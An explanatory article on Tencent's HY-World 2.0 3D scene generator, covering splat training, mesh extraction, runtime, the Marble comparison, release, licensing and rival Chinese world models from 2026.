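An absent splat adds no color and blocks no light from behind it. Training still calculates whether including the splat would improve the picture, so its probability can rise again.

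A further term in the loss favors scenes with fewer splats:

mask loss = λ × (average of M)²

Suppose three gray splats, each with an opacity of 0.9, lie one behind another on the road. Together they supply 99.9% of the pixel's color, and any two of them supply 99%. Removing one hardly changes the picture, so the mask loss pushes its probability down. A splat that forms part of a letter on the sign keeps a high probability because removing it would visibly damage the picture. The program permanently deletes splats whose probability stays close to zero.

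#### What the loss measures

The full loss adds up these terms:

| Term | What it measures | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Color | Differences between the drawing and the picture in pixels, local structure and the features of a neural network | Correct colors and sharp detail |
| Depth | Differences from the aligned depth maps | Surfaces at the right distance |
| Normals | 1 − cos(angle between the two normals) | Smooth, correctly tilted surfaces |
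| Shape | How stretched each splat is | Fewer needle-like splats |
| Mask | How many splats are present | A smaller scene |

Only the sampled pictures have aligned depth maps, so the depth term applies only to them. The normals come from MoGe2, the model that estimated the panorama's depth. They need no alignment, so Tencent uses them for every picture. The penalty is only 0.015 for a normal that is off by 10 degrees, but 0.5 for one that is off by 60 degrees.

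The formula for the color term in *HY-World 2.0* adds SSIM, which measures how similar two images are in local structure. As written, the formula would reward drawings that look less like the pictures. The program presumably uses the usual 1 − SSIM.

Tencent's fixed colors also avoid a problem with view-dependent colors, which were often wrong when the camera moved to a new position. A car's paint may differ slightly between two generated pictures, and a splat whose color changes with the viewing direction can reproduce both versions instead of showing one consistent color.

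### A quarter of the splats at almost the same quality

Tencent tested these choices on 10 scenes, using 20 views of each to measure quality. LPIPS measures visible differences, and lower is better:

| Method | Splats | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full point cloud | 6.000 million | 25.176 | 0.209 |
| Thinned evenly | 1.000 million | 24.504 | 0.276 |
| Thinned, then allowed to grow | 5.254 million | 25.158 | 0.210 |
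| The same with MaskGaussian | 1.383 million | 25.017 | 0.216 |
| The same with no growth in the sky | 1.381 million | 25.023 | 0.215 |

The final version has 77% fewer splats than the full point cloud. Its PSNR is 0.15 dB lower, equivalent to the typical pixel error rising from about 5.5% to 5.6%. At 14 numbers per splat and four bytes per number, the uncompressed scene shrinks from 336 to 77 megabytes.

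MaskGaussian accounts for nearly all of this gain. The rule for the sky barely changes the scores, although Tencent introduced it to prevent obvious floaters. The test views may not show them, since they are most noticeable from positions far from the training pictures. The test also probably compares the scenes with other generated pictures, since no photos of an invented street exist. In that case, PSNR measures how closely the splats reproduce WorldStereo's output, including its mistakes.

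*ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) describes a similar system, built for the map service Amap, with an added repair step. After the system fits the splats, an image model sharpens views rendered from them, and the system refits the splats to the sharpened views. It does this twice. The system also learns a color correction for each picture to keep lighting differences out of the splats. HY-World 2.0 has neither step and depends more on WorldStereo 2.0 to produce pictures that already match.

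### One mesh for the whole scene

To make the collision mesh, the program draws a depth map of the finished scene from every training view and combines the maps on a 3D grid. For each grid point, it averages the views' estimates of the signed distance to the nearest surface. If three views put the car's door 2, 3 and 4 centimeters in front of a point, the average is 3 centimeters. The program ignores large distances because a view of the door doesn't show what lies far behind it. This method is called a truncated signed distance function (TSDF).

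Marching cubes, the algorithm Hunyuan3D 2.0 uses for objects, then turns the grid into triangles. The program deletes small disconnected pieces, most of which are probably floaters, and simplifies the rest so the mesh loads quickly. A real object that doesn't touch anything else, such as a lamp on a thin cable, could disappear from the mesh in the same step. Users would still see it but could walk through it.

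*ABot-3DWorld 0* uses a different method because depth maps drawn from imperfect splats can be noisy. The program divides the space around the camera's path into small cubes, adds up how much light the splats in each would block, and puts a surface around the filled cubes. It then encloses the scene in six invisible walls so users can't walk out. Tencent doesn't describe such a boundary.

The mesh in HY-World 2.0 is a single surface covering the road, the houses and the car. A character can climb stairs or bump into the car, but a game developer can't move the car down the street, because the mesh doesn't mark where the car ends and the road begins. The splats aren't divided into objects either.

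HY-World 1.0 was better suited to this because it kept foreground layers separate from a painted background. In HY-World 2.0, someone would have to cut the car out of both the splats and the mesh, then invent the road underneath, which no camera captured. WorldNav locates the car's points when it plans the paths, so Tencent has some of the information needed to separate the car, but the technical report doesn't describe using it this way.

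### WorldLens, the display software

The abstract of *HY-World 2.0* introduces WorldLens, a platform for displaying the finished scenes and exploring them with a character. The abstract lists efficient collision detection, compatibility with different game engines and automatic image-based lighting as its features. Image-based lighting uses a picture of the surroundings to light an object, so a character in a sunset scene would take on some of the sunset's color.

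The report mentions WorldLens again in its conclusion but has no section on it, and doesn't explain how its lighting works or how many frames per second it can display. The results include pictures of characters on stairs and in furnished rooms, where the extracted mesh handles collisions. The pictures show that a character can move through the scenes, but not how smoothly.

The abstract also mentions "training-rendering co-design" without defining it. This may refer to choices such as fixed colors and fewer splats, which make the trained scene easier to display.

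### Twelve minutes per scene

Tencent measured how long each part of the process takes on Nvidia H20 data-center GPUs:

| Step | Time (seconds) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the panorama | 15 | 2% |
| Planning the camera paths | 182 | 26% |
| Generating the views | 286 | 40% |
| Estimating and aligning depth | 102 | 14% |
| Training the splats | 127 | 18% |
| Total | 712 | 100% |

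The total is almost 12 minutes, although it is rounded down to 10 in the text. Planning takes surprisingly long for a step that generates no pictures, probably because it includes estimating depth in 42 views of the panorama, finding the objects and building the NavMesh.

The table doesn't give the number of GPUs, which makes the times hard to interpret. Tencent says it split the work of all the neural networks across several GPUs, used lower-precision numbers, and reused some results between denoising steps. If it used eight GPUs throughout, as it did when timing the first WorldStereo, one scene would take about 1.6 GPU-hours, and a user with one GPU would wait much longer than 12 minutes.

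*ABot-3DWorld 0* specifies that it used four Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards. Generating the panoramic video takes about 12 minutes and reconstruction another 10, so the whole process takes at least 22 minutes. The two systems' times can't be compared directly without knowing how many GPUs Tencent used.

### The comparison with Marble

The main commercial rival to Tencent's world models is Marble, from World Labs, a startup founded in 2024 and led by computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Marble also turns text or pictures into 3D scenes made of splats, but World Labs doesn't release the model's weights. World Labs announced Marble's general release on November 12, 2025, after two months of testing with selected users (*Marble*, 2025).

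Marble offers much the same output as HY-World 2.0. Users can export the splats along with a collision mesh for simple game physics, according to World Labs. A more detailed, textured mesh requires a more expensive plan and takes up to an hour to produce.

Tencent gave HY-World 2.0 and Marble the same panorama and, in a separate test, the same ordinary picture, then showed views of the finished scenes side by side. According to Tencent, Marble often departed from the input, and its scenes became blurred or incomplete when the camera moved far from the starting point. Tencent said HY-World 2.0 kept closer to the input and preserved more detail on fences, cars and furniture.

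Tencent chose the scenes and the camera positions, and it gives no scores for either system. Every generated scene looks bad from some positions, so the choice of camera can affect the comparison. Marble would look much worse from a camera placed just outside the area it covers well but inside the area that WorldNav planned for.

The missing scores are also hard to explain. Tencent used automatic measures and user studies elsewhere in the same report, and Marble's splats can be exported, so it could have rendered both systems' scenes from the same positions and asked people which they preferred. In the abstract, Tencent calls the results "comparable" to Marble's, but in the section with the pictures it says that HY-World 2.0 outperforms Marble in detail and consistency.

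#### Marble has changed since the test

Tencent tested Marble 1.0 as it was on March 30, 2026. Three days later, World Labs added Marble 1.1 and Marble 1.1 Plus, according to its *Release notes* (2026). HY-World 2.0 came out two weeks after that, so its comparison was already out of date.

The new versions address some of the weaknesses that Tencent criticized. World Labs' *Choosing a model* describes 1.1 as higher quality and 1.1 Plus as a model for larger scenes. The Plus version extends a scene by up to five blocks of space, called "dynamic cubes." A scene costs 1,500 credits plus 300 for each cube, so the largest costs twice as much as an ordinary one. The same page now calls Marble 1.0 a legacy model.

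On September 1, 2026, World Labs presented a successor, *Atlas* (2026). Atlas is a single model that generates pictures, video and depth maps from chosen camera positions, and its output can be converted into splats. HY-World 2.0 divides this work among several models. World Labs released Atlas on November 12, 2026, with a tool for turning splats into meshes, and plans to use the model in future versions of Marble.

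World Labs published scores for Atlas, but none for complete scenes. In one test, Atlas received several pictures with their camera poses and estimated the 3D position of every pixel. Its average error over seven datasets was 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the best of five open-source models. On Tanks and Temples, one of those models did slightly better than Atlas.

In another test, people judged which of two videos followed a camera path more closely, and they preferred Atlas to five video generators in 75% to 94% of votes. Atlas received exact camera poses while the other models received only a written description of the path, so its large lead is unsurprising.

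World Labs may soon have far more computing power. On September 28, 2026, it agreed to join the chipmaker AMD, and it expects the deal to close by the end of the year (World Labs, 2026).

#### No neutral test so far

There doesn't seem to be an independent comparison of HY-World 2.0 with any version of Marble. *ABot-3DWorld 0* uses both as its main baselines, but its developers are testing their own system.

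They also criticize HY-World 2.0 much as Tencent criticized Marble. In panoramas made from the same pictures, they found that their own model preserved the input's lighting, colors and style more faithfully than HY-Pano 2.0. They acknowledge that their model did slightly worse in views straight up and down and produced less varied open landscapes. As in Tencent's comparison, the evidence consists of pictures the developers selected themselves.

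## Release, license and reception

Tencent announced HY-World 2.0 as open source on April 16, 2026, but took another month to release everything needed to turn a text prompt or a picture into a 3D scene. People outside Tencent need to run the models themselves to check its results.

### A release in three steps

| Date (2026) | What Tencent released | What users could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Technical report, WorldMirror 2.0 | Reconstruct a real place from photos or video |
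| May 11 | HY-Pano 2.0 | Generate a panorama |
| May 18 | WorldStereo 2.0 and the code for planning paths, generating views and fitting splats | Turn a panorama into a 3D scene |

In the *HY-World 2.0* technical report, Tencent wrote "We release all model weights, code, and technical details," but it had not yet released all of them when the report appeared. An April copy of the repository reads "We will release" and marks everything except the report and WorldMirror 2.0 as coming soon.

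In the meantime, Tencent suggested its older models as substitutes, HY-World 1.0 for the panorama and the first WorldStereo for the new views. Users still lacked WorldNav, which plans the camera paths, and the code that combines the views into a scene.

At first, the complete system ran only on Tencent's website. Users had to apply for access, according to Zhitong Finance's *Tencent releases and open-sources the Hunyuan 3D World Model 2.0* (2026). The technology blog KOCPC reported a queue for the free trial.

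By July, Tencent had changed the sentence on the *HY-World 2.0* model card to the past tense: "We released all model weights, code, and technical details." The Chinese version of the page leaves out "all," which is more accurate. Tencent has released the weights of all three main models, and WorldNav has no weights because it follows fixed rules. But the released code is inference code, which runs finished models.

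Tencent's open-source plan doesn't include training code or training data. The released "trainer" script fits the splats of a single scene and can't train WorldStereo, the view generator. A studio that wanted to train WorldStereo on the studio's own art style would have to write or adapt the training code itself. Tencent did release training code for Hunyuan3D 2.1 and HY-World 1.5.

WorldLens, the display software, isn't in the April or July version of the plan either, so people who run HY-World 2.0 themselves need another program to display the splats. To walk around as a character, they also need a game engine or similar software. Tencent offers a character mode on its website.

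Tencent gives reproducibility as a reason for the release. Other researchers can now generate and measure scenes, which could, for example, resolve the inconsistency in the F1 scores from Tencent's single-image reconstruction test. They would need the same camera paths, some of which Tencent designed by hand. Without the training code and data, they can't check how much of the improvement over earlier models came from the new methods and how much from more data.

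### What hardware it needs

The size of the models gives a rough idea of how much graphics memory the system needs. The stages run one after another, so the largest model sets the minimum. This table assumes two bytes per parameter:

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| HY-Pano-2 | 80 billion | 160 GB |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 17 billion | 34 GB |
| WorldMirror 2.0 | 1.2 billion | 2.4 GB |

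Running a model takes more memory than storing its weights. WorldMirror 2.0, for instance, used about 15 gigabytes for 32 small pictures. The closest guide to HY-Pano-2's memory needs is Tencent's *HY-WU*, an image-editing model whose base also has 80 billion parameters. Tencent recommends running HY-WU on at least four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, or eight with 40.

HY-WU's base model uses only 13 billion of its parameters at a time. This reduces computation but not memory use, because each piece of the image may need different parameters, so all of them have to stay in memory. If HY-Pano-2 works the same way, it probably needs three or four large data-center GPUs.

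Some ways of making a scene need less memory. The smaller HY-Pano-2-Qwen probably needs about 40 gigabytes for its weights, including the base model, and a user who already has a 360-degree photo can skip the panorama generator. WorldStereo 2.0 is then the main obstacle for home users, since its 34 gigabytes of weights don't fit on a 24-gigabyte gaming card. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve that to 17 gigabytes, perhaps with some loss of quality.

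A single 80-gigabyte GPU might therefore be able to make a whole scene by running one stage at a time, but it would take longer than the 12 minutes Tencent measured on an unstated number of GPUs. The planning stage also has to load other companies' models, including the vision-language model Qwen3-VL.

Reconstruction is much easier to run. *Hunyuan World 2.0 (3D World Model)*, a guide from the GPU-rental marketplace Clore.ai, lists 12 to 24 gigabytes of graphics memory for WorldMirror 2.0, along with at least 32 gigabytes of system memory and 80 gigabytes of disk space. The guide recommends using smaller images if a 16-gigabyte card runs out of memory.

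Clore.ai puts the rent for a 24-gigabyte gaming card at about $0.50 to $2 a day, and for an 80-gigabyte A100 at $5 to $8, so four A100s would cost $20 to $32 a day. The company is advertising its own service, so its figures are probably low, but a small studio could afford to rent the hardware for a day or two even at several times the price.

To install the full system, users also have to build a modified version of the splatting software and a tool for navigation meshes. In April, Tencent recommended Python 3.10 and version 12.4 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. It now recommends Python 3.11 or later and CUDA 12.8, so someone who installed WorldMirror 2.0 in April may have to start again. Tencent advises users to get reconstruction working before they add the rest.

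### The license

HY-World 2.0 has its own license, listed in Clore.ai's guide as "tencent-hy-world-2.0-community." According to the guide, it is different from the standard MIT and Apache 2.0 licenses, which allow almost any use, including commercial use, and its commercial terms also differ from those of Hunyuan3D 2.1.

The software directory SourceForge lists *HY-World 2.0* under the MIT license, but the agreement that applies is in the file License.txt in Tencent's repository. A developer who relied on the SourceForge listing could build a product on terms Tencent never offered.

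Several important terms of that agreement remain unconfirmed: the countries where it applies, whether companies with many users need separate permission, whether outputs may be used to train other models, and which uses it prohibits. Developers should check these terms in License.txt before starting a project. Tencent has changed its terms from one model to another, so its older licenses are not a reliable guide.

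Tencent (2025) states in the opening lines of the license for Hunyuan3D 2.0, its object generator from January 2025, that the agreement does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. The agreement therefore gives people there no permission to use the model, and a game studio in Paris couldn't rely on the license even for a prototype.

People elsewhere accept the agreement by using the model, including through a hosted service. The agreement comes with an acceptable-use policy. Tencent (2025) excluded the same three territories from the license for its image generator HunyuanImage 3.0 that September.

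Tencent has since dropped at least part of this restriction for its language model *Hy3*. In a discussion on the model's page, a user in the EU thanked the company for listening to feedback and removing the "EU license blocks." Another user asked what the old terms had been and was told that people couldn't use the model in the EU at all. The discussion shows that developers had objected to the restriction, but it doesn't establish which terms apply to HY-World 2.0.

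### Whether it counts as open source

Tencent calls HY-World 2.0 open source. The most widely used definition of the term comes from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that reviews software licenses. Under its Open Source Definition, a license can't discriminate against people, groups or fields of work. A license may remind users to obey export laws, but it can't include export restrictions of its own.

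The Hunyuan3D 2.0 license fails this test because it excludes everyone in the EU, the UK and South Korea. A public catalog of licenses that reproduces Tencent's agreement classes it as "source-available," meaning that people can read the code and often use it, but under restrictions.

The initiative also has a separate definition for AI, published in 2024, and HY-World 2.0 falls short of it whatever its license allows. That definition requires three things:

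- the model's parameters
- the complete code used to train and run the system
- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system

"Open weights" describes the release more accurately than "open source". Tencent has released the model weights and the code to run them, but its release plan doesn't include training code. The technical report also describes much of the data only in general terms. For HY-Pano 2.0, it mentions a "massive collection" of real panoramas and a large set of computer-generated scenes, but doesn't name the datasets or give the number of images.

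There is still a good case for releasing models this way. Developers can run the system on their own computers without uploading unreleased artwork, and they can keep using it if Tencent changes or closes its website. Researchers can reuse individual components in other systems. None of this is possible with Marble, whose weights World Labs keeps private, or with the newer Hunyuan3D models that Tencent offers only as a service.

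Territorial limits may also make a company more willing to release a model. Legal risk probably explains the exclusions in the Hunyuan3D 2.0 license. When Tencent published the license, the EU had a law that puts duties on AI developers, and South Korea had just passed one. The UK had no comparable law, so legal risk explains its exclusion less well.

But such licenses make more work for developers, who have to check a custom license for every model but need to read a standard one only once. On international teams, some members may not be legally allowed to use the same tools as their colleagues. Calling the models open source makes this worse by suggesting that the usual permissions apply, as SourceForge's mistake shows. Custom licenses are also avoidable, since Hy-Nomas, another Chinese world model from 2026, uses Apache 2.0.

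### Press coverage

Most of the early coverage followed Tencent's announcement closely. On April 16, CnTechPost's *Tencent open-sources HY-World 2.0 to turn text into playable 3D worlds* (2026) described HY-World 2.0 as open source and able to generate 3D assets from text or images. The website could generate them, but nobody could yet download the models it used. Lin likewise reported that Tencent had released and open-sourced a system for generating, reconstructing and simulating 3D environments, and suggested that it could shorten development times.

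KOCPC was more careful and listed what was available and what was still to come. Its performance figures are Tencent's own.

Clore.ai's guide, *Hunyuan World 2.0 (3D World Model)*, called HY-World 2.0 "fully open-source" while noting that two of its three main models hadn't been released yet. It also claimed there were "no closed competitors in this category," although Tencent's technical report compared the system with Marble. These articles and guides help establish what Tencent announced and when, but they add little evidence about how well the system works.

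### How developers responded

In the first discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, *HY-World 2.0 demo?*, the user szykadam asked whether there was an online demo or a paid cloud version. The reply linked to a demo on another user's account. The developer cocktailpeanut published a launcher for WorldMirror 2.0 on Pinokio, a program that makes AI tools easier to install. The launcher requires an Nvidia GPU.

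Reconstruction was available to developers a month before scene generation and runs on a gaming graphics card, which may have shaped early impressions of HY-World 2.0. Someone who tried only WorldMirror 2.0, the reconstruction model, would not have seen how well the system generates the parts of a scene that a picture doesn't show.

GitHub stars and model downloads suggest moderate interest. By May 27, nine days after the last part of the release, the *HY-World 2.0* repository had 2,105 stars, which users give to bookmark or recommend a project. On July 22, the *HY-World 2.0* model card showed 2,241 downloads over the previous month. As of June, Hunyuan3D 2.0 had about 38 times as many monthly downloads, even though it was more than a year older.

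The difference in downloads may not reflect disappointment with the scenes. An object generator is useful to anyone who needs a single chair or character, and the full version of HY-World 2.0 requires hardware that few people own. Hugging Face counts downloads by requests for certain files, so the totals depend partly on how a model's files are organized.

### Tests by other researchers

Research papers provide better evidence, but most of the groups that tested HY-World 2.0 were presenting a competing system. The papers on Valerant, World-delta and InfiniSplat v2 all report better results for those systems, on tests their developers chose. They are more useful for identifying specific weaknesses in HY-World 2.0, such as mismatches between generated views, than for ranking the systems.

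The benchmark papers SpatialBench, SceneMemBench and WBench compare many systems on the same tasks, but their scores can't be applied to HY-World 2.0. SpatialBench tested WorldMirror 1.0, and the other two tested Tencent's interactive video model from 2025.

Within Tencent, Zuo and colleagues reported mixed results for HY-Pano 2.0, and Yin and colleagues used only the final stage of HY-World 2.0 in their own system.

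ConsistWorld used WorldStereo to generate two cameras' views of the same place. Tencent didn't design WorldStereo for this, and a hosted service that produced only finished scenes wouldn't have allowed it.

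## Chinese open-weight world models for games in 2026

HY-World 2.0 stores its scenes, but most of the world models that Chinese companies released for games later in 2026 generate video. Some can run for half an hour or more, and others need only one gaming graphics card. By autumn, several teams had adopted a third approach, in which ordinary code keeps track of the world and a video generator only draws it.

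### Happy Oyster: a rival without weights

Alibaba presented Happy Oyster on April 16, 2026, the same day Tencent announced HY-World 2.0. Users had to join a waiting list, and Alibaba published no weights, code or benchmark scores at launch, according to Build Fast with AI's *Tencent & Alibaba Drop World Models on the Same Day* (2026). *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for long sessions, classifies Happy Oyster as closed-source.

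Happy Oyster has a Directing mode, in which users type what should happen, and a Wandering mode, in which they move around. *Hy-Nomas* (2026), Tencent's paper on its own video world model, reports that these are separate models, so users can't combine both kinds of control in one video.

### LingBot-World 2.0: an hour of video

Robbyant, an Ant Group company, released LingBot-World 2.0 on July 9. Its main model has 14 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's Wan 2.2. The paper, *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026), reports that a distilled version is fast enough for 720p video at 60 frames per second. Characters can walk, shoot, cast spells and use a bow, and several players can enter the same world.

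An ordinary video generator lets every frame draw on later ones, which a live model can't do because the player hasn't acted yet. Robbyant therefore trained the model from an early stage to generate forward in time, but kept some attention in both directions to preserve image quality. Alongside the generator, one AI agent plans what the character does and another proposes events such as rain or enemy reinforcements.

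In Robbyant's own one-hour test, the picture stayed sharp and the scene coherent, according to 3DM's *蚂蚁灵波世界模型2.0正式发布！两大首创* (2026). In *AI 开服了*, however, 樊 (2026) tried the system and summarized the limits that Robbyant admits. If a player opens a door, walks away and returns much later, the model tends to generate a similar area without keeping the door open. Characters sometimes pass through objects, and their appearance can drift slowly. In *WorldRoamBench*'s third-person results, LingBot-World 2.0 likewise ranked first for visual quality but fourth of five models for memory.

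At first, developers could download only the code for running LingBot-World 2.0 and one set of 14B weights, according to *LingBot-World 2.0* (2026), an introduction on a Korean PyTorch forum. In September, Robbyant added three more models, including one with 1.3 billion parameters that runs in real time on a single consumer GPU. 杨 (2026) reports in *蚂蚁灵波开源三款 LingBot-World 2.0 世界模型* that running at the full 720p and 60 frames per second needs more computing power.

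Before the launch, 爱范儿's *LingBot-World 2.0 实测* (2026) reported that Robbyant planned a non-commercial license for the 14B model and a commercial license for the small model. Under those terms, a studio couldn't use the 14B model, the better of the two, in a game it sells.

### Matrix-Game 3.5: memory organized by place

Skywork, part of the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, presented Matrix-Game 3.5 on July 19. The model has 5 billion parameters and generates 720p video at up to 20 frames per second on one GPU. Skywork distilled the model to denoise in three steps and removed about 75% of the VAE's decoder.

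Earlier versions of Matrix-Game stored whole frames and retrieved the relevant ones, much as WorldPlay does. Version 3.5 cuts old frames into small patches and records where each one belongs in 3D space. For a new view, the program retrieves only the patches that should be visible and arranges them as they would look from there, according to *Matrix-Game 3.5* (2026). The stored patches resemble the point cloud in Tencent's Voyager, but they only guide the video generator, and users don't get them as an editable scene.

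Voyager had trouble with moving objects. Skywork filters them out before storing the patches and uses separate reference images to keep characters recognizable, as 智东西's *Matrix-Game 3.5WAIC首发！开源世界模型一哥，这次要“造世界”不只是“拍视频* (2026) explains.

幸 (2026), in *世界模型迎来「中国引领时刻」，昆仑万维 Matrix-Game 3.5 要迈向真实世界*, presents this design as the answer to MemoBench, which tests whether objects are still present and in the right state when they come back into view. The best of ten models scored 0.58 out of 1. But the article's explanation of how Matrix-Game 3.5 solves the problem lists design changes and gives no MemoBench score for the new model. 智东西 describes the whole series as open source but doesn't name a license for version 3.5.

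Frame rate alone doesn't show how responsive a game feels. *ABot World 0 5B LF* (2026), another open-weight model from July, produces 16 frames per second at 720p on an Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card. But the picture takes 1.2 seconds to respond to the player's input, which is too slow for most action games.

### Hy-Nomas: Tencent's own return to video

In October, Tencent released Hy-Nomas, a video world model with 8 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 license. Users can type any instruction, move the camera, or alternate between the two in one session. A language model uses the earlier video to expand each request into a detailed description, and Hy-Nomas generates the next segment from that description.

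#### Stopping actions from repeating

Tencent found that early versions repeated actions from earlier instructions. For example, if the first instruction is "the knight opens the gate" and the second is "the knight walks through," the knight may open the gate again when the generator can still draw on the first instruction during the second segment.

The solution was to separate descriptions from actions. The model can use the text describing the castle throughout the video, but the text about opening the gate only during the seconds when the gate should open. It can still draw on the earlier video, which shows the open gate, so the gate can stay open after the instruction is gone.

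#### Fitting a minute into memory

Hy-Nomas also compresses video more than the Tencent generator it builds on. Its VAE reduces width and height to 1/32 and combines four frames into one. At 1,280 by 704 pixels, each latent frame has 40 × 22 = 880 tokens. A minute of video at 24 frames per second becomes 360 latent frames, or 316,800 tokens, which is within the 360,000 Tencent used in training. With the older generator's reduction to 1/16, the same minute would have four times as many positions.

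For longer videos, the software keeps only a limited part of the history on the GPU. A 100-second video in seven segments needed 20.5 gibibytes of GPU memory, so it fits on an RTX 4090 gaming card. The savings come partly from moving idle parts of the model to main memory, which takes time.

#### Results against three rivals

Tencent built a 280-case test and had trained annotators compare Hy-Nomas with Genie 3, Happy Oyster and LingBot-World 2.0. For typed instructions, the annotators judged that Hy-Nomas followed the prompt better than Happy Oyster in 65% of cases and better than LingBot-World in 75%. For camera control, Hy-Nomas won more comparisons than it lost against all three models, but by smaller margins.

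Its results on memory were weaker. In 60 cases, the camera left an object and later came back to it:

| Rival | Hy-Nomas better | Tie | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 13.3% | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| Happy Oyster | 30.0% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | 58.3% | 40.0% | 1.7% |

Hy-Nomas led Happy Oyster by only four cases, 18 to 14. Tencent ran the test and gave rivals that needed a starting image the first frame of Hy-Nomas's video, which may have favored Hy-Nomas. The loss to Genie 3 is more convincing because Tencent had no reason to exaggerate it.

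Developers can adapt Hy-Nomas to their own style with about 100 example videos. When Tencent did this with film footage, annotators preferred the adapted model for following prompts (35% wins, 24% losses), but its camera control got worse (19% wins, 37% losses). A studio that adapts the model to its art style would probably also need examples with varied camera movement.

### Code World Model 2.0: code keeps the state, a generator draws it

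Hy-Nomas and the other video models must generate what happens and how it looks at the same time. *AnyGameRenderer* (2026) lists three game requirements that such models have trouble meeting: exact numbers of characters or objects, scripted events, and rules that hold for minutes.

*Code World Model* (August 2026) uses a coding agent, a language model that writes and changes programs. The program determines what happens, and a video model generates the visuals. In November, Ant Group, Westlake University and Zhejiang University released version 2.0, which mainly improves the visuals.

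#### One moment in a race

In one demonstration, a player steers a car with a gamepad. The program updates the state, draws a rough version of the scene, called a proxy, and passes it to the generator:

new state = f(old state, player's action)

proxy = h(new state, camera)

picture = R(proxy, earlier pictures, reference picture, text)

*AgentGarten* (2026), which describes a related system for training AI agents, uses this division in a more formal notation.

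Suppose the car is 100 meters along the track and moving at 30 meters per second. One frame later, at 24 frames per second, the program puts it at 100 + 30/24 = 101.25 meters. If the finish line is at 101 meters, the program also raises the lap count from 2 to 3. The proxy shows a plain box at the new position, and the generator turns it into a white sports car on wet asphalt.

If the generator draws the car slightly too far to the left, the program still records its position as 101.25 meters. The pictures never go back into f, so drawing mistakes can't build up in the state. They can affect it only indirectly, when the player reacts to a misleading picture. In a pure video model, a small drawing mistake can become part of the world.

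But a box doesn't specify the color of the car or the lettering on a billboard. The generator has to take these from the reference picture, the text and earlier frames. A billboard that the reference picture doesn't show could therefore have different lettering on the next lap, even though it stands in the same place.

#### Rough and detailed proxies

The generator, Invoker-Render, accepts five kinds of proxy:

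- maps that color each area by type, such as road or building
- a few 3D boxes
- outlines of the main characters or objects
- simple shaded 3D shapes
- boxes combined with skeletons

A box is enough for a car, but a fighting game also needs the positions of arms and legs. The generator makes up a person's steps and arm movements if it is given only a box, rather than a skeleton whose pose it can follow.

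The team trained Code World Model 2.0's generator on about 200 hours of video, according to 机器之心's *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026). Software reconstructed the scene in each video and produced proxies with different amounts of detail, so the generator learned to produce the same finished picture from any of them.

#### Training for long sessions

The live version has to continue from frames it generated earlier, so the team trained it in three stages. They first trained it on real earlier frames and slightly damaged copies of them, then used distillation to reduce generation to four denoising steps. Finally, they trained it on long videos it had generated itself. This taught it to keep a red car red even when the previous frames had started to fade.

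Each chunk of video would normally take six passes through the network: four to remove noise, one to store the finished chunk and one to read the next proxy. The released software combines the last two with the first denoising pass, which leaves four.

#### What the team measured

The team compared Invoker-Render with three other live generators on 140 test sequences. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only judge, rated Invoker-Render better in 92.9%, 82.9% and 62.9% of the comparisons, so Invoker-Render lost about 52 of 140 to the strongest rival. In the rivals' videos, a deer lost its antlers and a red sports car faded to off-white.

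The best-known result is a demonstration of one race, a 30-minute drive without a cut or a reset. The technical report's side-by-side comparisons of long drives last just under five minutes each. Driving also suits the system well, because the program supplies the shape of the road and the player rarely checks whether the scenery has changed.

Speed is the main weakness. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) reports that an earlier live version took 5.1 seconds to generate 17 frames on one Nvidia H200 data-center GPU. Those frames last 0.7 seconds, so it ran about seven times too slowly for live play. Version 2.0 comes with software for eight GPUs, but 机器之心 gives no frame rate for it. The 24 frames per second in the model's specification is the video's playback rate, as Local Model Watch's *「invoker-render-1.0」33Bの因果的ストリーミングDiT動画生成モデル* (2026) points out.

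The generator has 33 billion parameters, and the main download is 132 gigabytes. Its license label combines Apache 2.0 with CC BY-NC 4.0, which prohibits commercial use, so a studio would have to find out which parts each license covers.

#### Similar systems

Matrix-Game 4.0, from October, also uses code for the rules and a video model for the pictures. Version 3.5, from three months earlier, used a video model alone. Version 4.0 responds to a key press in 112 milliseconds on one RTX 5090, about a tenth of ABot World's delay. A coding agent can change the rules during play. In a driving game, for example, it added a time trial with checkpoints and collision penalties.

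*PlayGen2* (2026) also keeps a separate state, but updates it with a trained model instead of code. This could help with behavior that is hard to program, though a learned update can be wrong in ways that a line of code can't.

### Genie 4 as the closed reference point

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in late October. It generates worlds from text or pictures and is Google's first live world model with sound. Only selected testers have access, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Gemini models work in the background to keep the world consistent, but longer sessions still show visible errors (*Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs*, gen-ai.news, 2026).

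Tencent compared Hy-Nomas with the older Genie 3, which already had better memory than Hy-Nomas, so the comparisons don't show how far open models are behind Google now. Closed models also led in a broader ranking of 16 world models by the Beijing research institute BAAI, averaging 48.7 against 30.3 for open models, according to 钛媒体's *世界模型变天了*.

### Tencent's case for stored scenes, row by row

In a table on the *HY-World 2.0* model card, Tencent claims that its stored scenes are better than video world models on playing time, consistency, control, cost and engine import. The later systems weaken some of these claims more than others.

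Players can stay in a stored scene for as long as they like, but generated video can now also last much longer than a minute. Robbyant reports an hour for LingBot-World 2.0, and Code World Model 2.0 ran for 30 minutes. Both are developers' own demonstrations, but most players would stop sooner, so playing time is now a weak argument for storing a scene.

Tencent's claim holds for consistency. A door in HY-World 2.0 stays the same because it is generated only once. By contrast, LingBot-World 2.0 can fail to keep an open door open, and Hy-Nomas often changes objects after they leave the camera's view. Code World Model 2.0 keeps the layout fixed but not every surface.

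Code World Model 2.0 uses code to provide the control that pure video lacked. It can enforce a lap count or a speed limit exactly, although the picture may not match perfectly. Its cars can also drive, unlike the parked car in a HY-World 2.0 scene.

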